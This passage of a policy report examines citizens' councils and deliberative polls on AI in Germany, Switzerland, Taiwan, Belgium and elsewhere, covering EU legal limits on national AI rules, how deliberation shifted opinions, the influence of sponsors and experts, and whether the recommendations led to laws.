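The civil rights association Humanistische Union wants to combine the Irish and Belgian approaches. In its *Warum wir eine Bürgerkammer fordern*, Dingeldey proposes a citizens' chamber of 160 members drawn by lot. They would work full time for two years, earn about as much as members of the Bundestag, and have a guaranteed right to return to their jobs. Half the chamber would change every year, and nobody could serve twice.

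The chamber would work through several steps:

1. It convenes a citizens' council on a particular subject, such as AI at work.
2. If the council recommends a new law, the Bundestag must consider the proposal and either adopt it, in whole or in part, or give reasons for rejecting it.
3. After a rejection, the chamber may drop the matter or write its own bill based on the recommendation.
4. The bill goes to a national referendum and becomes law if a majority approves it.

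The chamber could also send up to two Bundestag bills to a referendum each year if two thirds of its members, or 107 of 160, agreed.

Dingeldey accepts that, under the Basic Law, a council's recommendations must not bind the Bundestag. Under his plan, only the Bundestag and the voters would make laws, which avoids the most serious objection to Fairness Jetzt's demand. He acknowledges that the plan would still require several constitutional amendments. The chamber's power to force referendums and to start proceedings against politicians suspected of offences such as corruption could also revive the dispute about the chain of legitimation.

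Even with a good salary, fewer people would probably leave their jobs for two years than volunteered to give up a few weekends for the nutrition council. Those who left their jobs might also be less representative of the population.

### What a German council could decide on AI

Even a council whose decisions were binding could not give Germany back powers that it has transferred to the European Union. EU law takes precedence over national law, so authorities and courts would have to disregard a German rule that contradicted the AI Act, whether it came from the Bundestag or a council. How much a council could still decide depends on the proposal.

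If the council wanted to ban employers from using AI to decide whom to dismiss, Germany could probably adopt the ban under Article 2(11), the AI Act's exception for worker protection. The ban would have to apply to employers' use of the software rather than its sale, because a ban on sales would interfere with the common European market for AI systems.

A general ban on replacing people with AI would be much riskier. In 2016 the European Court of Justice examined a Greek rule that let a minister block mass dismissals. The judges accepted that a state may restrict dismissals to protect workers, but found that the Greek criteria were too vague and that the rule was incompatible with companies' freedom to establish themselves in another member state. A German rule would need precise conditions, such as a duty to offer retraining before dismissing someone whose work an AI system has taken over.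 It would also have to respect employers' rights under the Basic Law.

For voice actors, the German parliament's powers depend largely on whether the rule applies to a contract or to AI training in general. EU copyright law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has objected. Parliament cannot simply replace this right to object with a requirement to obtain consent first. How far the exception covers AI training is disputed. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that it did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

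Data protection law offers only limited help, because a company may process a voice recording on legal grounds other than consent, and Germany cannot generally abolish those grounds.

Germany has more freedom to regulate contracts. EU law requires fair pay for performers but lets member states choose how to achieve it, so Germany could probably forbid studios from making dubbing work conditional on consent to AI training. It can also protect people against imitation. In August 2025 a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, Bruce Willis's German voice, after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of his voice without permission. That judgment concerned the use of a cloned voice and would not by itself stop a company from training on recordings.

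A levy on AI would be easier to reconcile with EU law, since the AI Act contains no rules on taxes and member states largely set their own direct taxes. The levy must not discriminate against companies from other EU countries or give selected firms an unlawful subsidy. It may still fall mainly on foreign companies if they are the largest. The European Court of Justice accepted this in 2020 for Hungarian taxes that rose with a company's turnover.

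The greater obstacle to a levy is the Basic Law, which lists the types of tax the federal parliament may create. In 2017 the Constitutional Court declared a tax on nuclear fuel void because it fitted none of these types, and the state had to repay more than six billion euros. A council could recommend higher taxes on the profits of companies that use AI heavily, but lawyers would first have to find a permissible form for a new charge on every AI system or automated job.

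Germany has the least freedom over licences for the most capable models. A German law requiring a permit to release such a model would almost certainly conflict with the AI Act, which leaves the supervision of these models to the European Commission. A law requiring a permit to train one would also be hard to defend. The EU treaties let a member state ask to introduce stricter rules of its own, but only to protect the environment or the working environment, on the basis of new scientific evidence and because of a problem specific to that state. Germany would struggle to meet the last condition, because a model that people can use anywhere also poses a danger to other countries.

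The federal government could require independent safety tests for models it buys for its own offices, provided it treated suppliers equally. It could also set stricter limits for military and national security uses, which the AI Act exempts. Neither measure would impose a licensing requirement on the whole market.

A council that wanted such licences would have to take its demand to the EU. Under Article 23 of the Basic Law, the Bundestag can adopt a position on a proposed EU law, which the government must take into account in its negotiations. But normally only the Commission can propose a change to the AI Act, and the European Parliament must agree. Wedel (2024), in *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für KI in der EU*, told Germany's citizens' council on disinformation that Parliament adopted the original act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Normally, at least 15 of the 27 member states'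 governments must also approve a change, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population, of which Germany has about 19%.

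## What citizens' councils on AI have concluded and changed

Since 2023, organisers in several countries have brought residents together to discuss AI, usually choosing them through some form of random selection. These discussions give some evidence on whether people without technical training can judge questions about AI and whether anyone acts on their advice.

The members of a citizens' council write their own recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, participants rate ready-made proposals, discuss them in small groups, question experts and then rate the proposals again. A deliberative poll is better at measuring changes of opinion, but whoever writes the proposals controls the agenda.

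| Place and date | Format | Subject | Organiser or commissioner | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, autumn 2023 | Council | AI in general | Connected by Data, a campaign group | 11 |
| Germany, October 2023 | Poll | Behaviour of chatbots | Meta and Stanford University | 402 |
| Belgium, spring 2024 | Council | AI in general | Belgian government | 60 |
| Taiwan, March 2024 | Poll | AI and false information | Digital ministry | 447 |
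| Germany, March to May 2024 | Council | Disinformation | Bertelsmann Stiftung with the Interior Ministry | Over 120 |
| United States, October 2025 | Poll | Colorado's AI law | Stanford University | 254 |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | Council | AI in general | EPFL, a technical university | 40 |
| United States and India, November 2025 | Poll | AI agents | Stanford University with six companies | 503 |
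| European Union, autumn 2026 | Council | Democracy, including AI | European Commission | About 150 |

### A Swiss council on AI

The Swiss council is the closest recent model for what Fairness Jetzt wants, except that its advice was not binding. EPFL's AI centre in Lausanne organised it with the University of Geneva on its own initiative, and a Swiss foundation helped pay for it.

According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to take part for four days. That is 2.5% of those invited, compared with about 11% for the Bundestag's nutrition council. The organisers thought the technical subject might have discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI. If so, a German council would have to make a special effort to recruit such people, because the rules will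 affect them too.

A weighted lottery corrected some of the imbalance among the volunteers. University graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 38% of the 40 members. People who placed themselves on the political right were less willing to take part. They made up 11% of those who answered the questionnaire, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the members (three people).

The members met on two weekends. On the first, they heard experts, talked with two members of the national parliament and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second, they spent one day reducing these to five issues. The next day they wrote their proposals, voted where they had to choose and corrected the wording together.

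They agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards, a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. German voice actors want something close to this last proposal.

The members also addressed Fairness Jetzt's main concern, job losses to AI. They wanted professional associations and unions to set aside money for retraining people who lose their jobs, and politicians to adapt unemployment insurance. They also proposed a tax or levy on "providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI".

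The Swiss proposal states clearly who should pay, but a finance ministry would have to answer several questions before it could collect the levy. Suppose an employer closes an office and says that AI will do the work, as Ana-Maria Ioanid's employer did. Officials would have to check that reason and establish which of several programs had replaced the staff. The provider might be an American company that sold the same software to thousands of firms, most of which dismissed nobody. A levy on the employer would be easier to administer, but the proposal does not mention one.

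Most of the other proposals have similar gaps, with no rates, costs or deadlines, which is understandable after a single day of drafting. An advisory council can leave such details to officials and parliament, but a council whose decisions were binding would have to settle them itself or let somebody else decide what its rules mean in practice.

### How discussion changed people's views

At the end, 39 Swiss members filled in a questionnaire. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the shift was statistically significant. The organisers report no control group, so it is unclear how much of the shift was due to the discussions.

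Taiwan has more detailed figures. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned a university to hold a deliberative poll on how large online platforms should use AI against false information. On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in groups of about ten. The table gives results for the 436 who completed both surveys. The figures are taken or calculated from the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

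| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the AI algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that violate standards until they are corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Government should impose heavy fines on platforms for harmful use of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% | −2.5 |
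| AI has a positive effect on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% | +9.3 |
| AI has a negative effect on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% | +18.8 |

The drop in support for disclosing algorithms may be due to participants hearing arguments against it, for example that it may help fraudsters evade detection. Support for the neighbouring proposals fell by less than ten points, which suggests that participants considered the proposals separately rather than becoming more negative about everything. The drop doesn't show that their second answer was right, because a one-sided expert could have produced the same result.

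The share of participants who saw benefits in AI rose afterwards, as did the share who saw harm. The two shares add up to 111.4%, so at least 11.4% of participants agreed with both statements. A single question about whether people are for or against AI would not reveal this overlap.

In a knowledge test, the average number of correct answers rose modestly over the afternoon, from 3.48 to 3.97. About 88% of the participants had a college or university degree. The organisers had wanted about 54% of the group to be people who need a computer or the internet at work, but the actual share was 93%. The poll is therefore weak evidence of how people with little education or digital experience would cope with the subject.

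Taiwan's ministry reports no control group either, but Meta's forum in October 2023 had one. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes four separate deliberations, in Germany, Brazil, Spain and the United States. In Germany, the polling company YouGov questioned 4,272 members of its online panel and found 1,296 who were interested. It assigned 1,005 of them to the forum and 291 to a control group, which answered both surveys but did not join the discussions.

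The forum's 402 German participants discussed chatbots online for a weekend. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 56.4% to 61.0%, and the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar program rose from 61.7% to 69.0%. Some had apparently tried a chatbot because of the forum.

The control group is needed because opinions also change when nobody deliberates. People read the news, or they think about a subject for the first time because a survey asks about it. Researchers therefore subtract the change in the control group from the change among the participants:

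effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

If approval in the control group had risen by 2 points, for example, the discussions would account for only 2.6 of the 4.6 points. Even this calculation is imperfect, because about 40% of the Germans invited to the forum attended, while 81% of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may also be more open to changing their minds about them.

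Because the participants rated 38 proposals, opinion on about two of them (38 × 0.05) would appear to change at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance even if no one's views had moved. Large shifts on a few questions are therefore more convincing than a long list of small ones.

Participants in the Swiss council and in Meta's forum became more favourable to AI, while in Taiwan the share who saw harm grew by more than the share who saw benefits. Better information may explain the favourable shifts, since people who know a technology only from alarming headlines may worry less once they learn more. But the hosts may also have influenced the results, since a university AI centre organised the Swiss council and Meta makes chatbots. Nobody has run a comparable event hosted by a trade union or PauseAI, so it is hard to know how much the choice of host matters. Fairness Jetzt should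 at least expect that a council might become more favourable to AI.

### What the councils recommend

Germany's contribution is the "Forum gegen Fakes" ("Forum against Fakes"), a citizens' council on disinformation. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation, ran it with the Federal Interior Ministry and two other foundations. Renkamp, Roch and colleagues (2024) report in *Forum gegen Fakes* that more than 120 members met for nine days, six in Berlin and three online. The organisers selected members by age, sex, education, region, size of municipality and migration background. Evaluators had found that the nutrition council's quotas left out migration background.

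AI was one of the council's five themes. The members wanted labels on AI-generated content and better technology for identifying disinformation. Their most specific demand was that platforms spend 1% of their worldwide annual turnover on fighting disinformation.

The council also invited the public to comment and vote online. In the final vote, 73% supported labels on AI-generated content, but this is a poor estimate of opinion in Germany because participants were self-selected. The organisers count 423,992 participants in the online consultation by adding up three separate rounds, so anyone who took part in all three is counted three times. In the last round, 216,534 participants cast 623,048 votes on 28 measures, or fewer than three votes each on average.

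Labels are popular almost everywhere. The Taiwanese participants supported them, and in the survey before the Swiss council, 90% of respondents said an AI system should always tell users that they are dealing with a machine. The Swiss members then proposed labelling human work instead. Labels on AI content depend on honest users or reliable detection, and people who want to deceive will try to avoid them. Artists have a good reason to apply for a label on human work, but someone has to check that they made the work themselves.

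Councils have also recommended education. The Forum gegen Fakes wanted media literacy taught in schools and in courses for adults, and the Swiss council wanted training from childhood onwards. The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, which ended on 22 November 2026, also included media literacy among its proposals, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026). Such recommendations are easy to agree on because hardly anyone loses by them, but they leave open how companies should behave towards people who have had this training.

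The Belgian council met over three weekends while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Missions Publiques, a consultancy on public participation, summarises the council's nine messages as support for a responsible and ambitious approach that leaves nobody behind. Few politicians would object to that, so it is of limited use as advice.

People discussing specific products have reached more precise conclusions. In a forum on AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf, 503 people in the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial matters. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they became more open to such uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action, which a company could build into a product. In another Stanford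 forum, held with Meta, 550 people discussed AI in wearable devices such as smart glasses. The lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that Americans preferred to let individuals decide how to use them in public, while Indians slightly preferred government rules. Informed people in different countries can evidently want different rules, which is an argument for asking Germans separately.

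Jobs have received much less attention. The eleven members of the British People's Panel on AI, who followed public debates around the first AI safety summit in 2023, called for training to help workers through the transition. Stanford's poll on Colorado's AI law covered software that helps make decisions at work, in housing and in healthcare. Employment was not among the main topics of Meta's forum on chatbots. Only the Swiss council is known to have proposed that AI companies pay for job losses.

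The Swiss survey helps to explain this. Of those who answered, 59% were very or extremely concerned about job losses, compared with 81% for malicious uses such as hacking. When respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing unemployment and supporting workers received only 9% of all answers. The members still made work one of their five issues, perhaps because they were not limited to two. If Fairness Jetzt wants a council to deal with jobs, it should press for a question that mentions jobs.

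### Who chooses the experts and pays the bill

The Swiss council also shows how hard it is to judge whether experts influenced the members. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, the organiser, introduced the members to AI on the first day and spoke to them again on the second. His topics included Swiss AI initiatives. The members later recommended long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL first among possible recipients, followed by other universities and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped develop.

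The members may well have reached this view independently. In the survey before the council, 57% of respondents expressed high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. But the members had heard about the subject from a speaker whose organisation stood to gain. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though people can sincerely consider an organiser neutral without noticing which options it left out.

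Stanford's method includes some safeguards. An advisory committee checks the briefing material, which sets out arguments for and against each proposal. Participants in small groups then choose questions for a panel of experts with competing views. For the forum on agents, critics of the industry such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, helped vet the material.

A German council could test how much its experts influence its conclusions. The organisers could divide the members into two groups by lot, with employers choosing most of the speakers for one group and trade unions choosing most of the speakers for the other. They could then compare the groups' recommendations before bringing everyone together. Recommendations that both groups supported would deserve more confidence. The method would cost more and make each group smaller.

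Company sponsorship raises the question of who sets the agenda. Meta selected the four countries for its forum on chatbots, and the participants discussed how human a chatbot should seem and whether it may discuss offensive topics. Meta could accept almost any answer to these questions. The twelve main topics did not include whether companies should release such systems more slowly or compensate people whose work they had used to train them.

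Foundations and ministries have interests too. The Bertelsmann Stiftung is a major shareholder in the media group Bertelsmann, which owns the broadcaster RTL, and the Forum gegen Fakes recommended strengthening quality journalism. There is no evidence that the foundation steered members towards that recommendation, and a council on disinformation could hardly ignore journalism. In Taiwan, trust in the ministry that commissioned the poll rose by about nine points during the event. That may reflect a good experience with the organisers as much as an informed opinion of their policies.

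In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' council independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would make the council's advice more credible, but companies and governments would still have to carry it out, and they may feel less obliged to answer a body they did not ask for. EPFL's council was independent of the government in this sense, and no official reply to it is known.

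The Bundestag would be a better sponsor for a German citizens' council on AI than a technology company, because it can pass laws and includes parties with opposing views on AI. Those parties could also agree on speakers from different sides.

### Can a council keep up with AI?

The Forum gegen Fakes started its online consultation in January 2024 and handed over its report in September. In the meantime, the EU adopted the AI Act, which already contained rules on labelling AI-generated content. The European Parliament approved the act on 13 March, two days before the forum's citizens' council first met, and the member states gave their final approval on 21 May, three days before the council's last weekend. The Belgian council was also late, holding its first session about two months after EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the act in December 2023.

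Rules can also change after people have discussed them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberation in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered Colorado's law on AI systems that make or influence important decisions. Their control groups had 273 and 67 members, respectively. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that Colorado had narrowed the law by July 2026, after a federal lawsuit and pressure from Washington. The separate Colorado group was also too small to measure opinion in the state precisely, because with 52 participants the margin of error for a result near 50% is about 14 percentage points either way.

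The technology also changes. Meta's 2023 forum covered chatbots that answer questions, but two years later Stanford had to ask about agents that act for their users. Knowing whether people think a chatbot should remember past conversations is little help in deciding whether an agent may spend its user's money.

One reply to this objection is to make the council permanent. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a report recommending a permanent citizens' council on AI and society for Britain. Such a council could consider an important new system without waiting for a new budget and organising team. But members who served for a long time would become less like the general public, while replacing them often would mean that each new group had to learn the basics. The German-speaking Community in Belgium handles this by letting a small permanent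 group call new councils on particular subjects.

Stanford repeats its forums instead. It planned another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies. Repeating the forums can show how opinions change over time if some questions stay the same.

Taiwan's Cabinet approved bills against online fraud on 9 May 2024, 47 days after the poll, so any influence the poll had on them was fast. But a single afternoon gives people enough time only to rate proposals, not to write them. Germany could ask a council to work for several months on lasting questions, such as who should pay for retraining, and hold short polls when the government has to react to something new.

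### What became of the recommendations

Taiwan is the only case in which a politician in charge has claimed that the participants' advice became law. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, said that three ideas passed the final vote and that more than 85% of the participants were happy with the package. Tang also said that the law was regulating advertisements two months after the event, and elsewhere that scam advertisements impersonating other people fell by more than 94% within a year of the anti-fraud act taking effect.

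Parliament passed the act in July 2024, almost four months after the poll. The bill required foreign platforms to register with the government, appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and disclose their advertising clients, the Taipei Times (2024) reported when the Cabinet approved it. Platforms that fail to remove demonstrably fake and misleading content, such as invented celebrity endorsements, face large fines, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*.

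It is less certain how much of this came from the participants. Tang had announced plans to regulate large advertising platforms on 7 March, more than two weeks before they met, though under a different law, according to an earlier report in the Taipei Times (2024). The ministry's published results contain no vote on a package and no proposal specifically about fraudulent advertising. But they show strong support for fines and for labels on AI-generated content, and the anti-fraud bill contained a duty to disclose deepfakes in advertisements. The ministry described the bill more cautiously than Tang did, as in line with public expectations.

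The poll probably gave the government political support for something it already wanted to do. That would still be useful, because it could show parliament that the public accepted strict rules for platforms, but it is a weaker effect than writing the law. The fall in scam advertisements does not show that the poll had a larger effect, since the act could have worked just as well without it.

The ministry also met large technology companies in April 2024. The companies were positive about submitting their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre and presented tools for detecting AI-generated content. But the ministry had opened the centre the previous December, and the companies had already introduced or planned the tools. In *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, Liu (2024) lists changes in knowledge and opinions among the poll's outcomes but does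 not mention a new law.

Germany's Interior Ministry said it would use the Forum gegen Fakes report to prepare the government's strategy on disinformation. The governing coalition collapsed two months after the report was handed over, and it is unknown whether any of the 15 recommendations affected what the state did. The rule on labelling AI content cannot be credited to the council, because the EU had adopted it first.

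The six companies behind Stanford's forum on agents were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, and a Meta vice president said technology served people better when it reflected their expectations. Neither announced a change to a product. It is also unknown whether Meta changed its chatbots because of the 2023 forum.

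The European Commission is a more promising recipient because it can propose changes to the AI Act. The citizens' panel that ended in November gave it 23 recommendations, and the Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists AI as one of the panel's main topics. The Commission says the recommendations will inform its work on democratic resilience, but it has had only two weeks to act on them. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has asked for a citizens' council on AI itself, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Politicians who ask for advice may be more likely to respond to it, although the council was only one of the committee's 85 recommendations.

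The Belgian, German, Swiss and European councils produced 67 recommendations or key messages (9 + 15 + 20 + 23). None is known to have led to a law, a rule or a company decision. At most three ideas from the deliberative polls, the ones Tang mentions, are known to have done so, and the poll's part in those is uncertain. The true number could be higher, because the effects of the British panel, the Colorado poll and the company forums are unknown.
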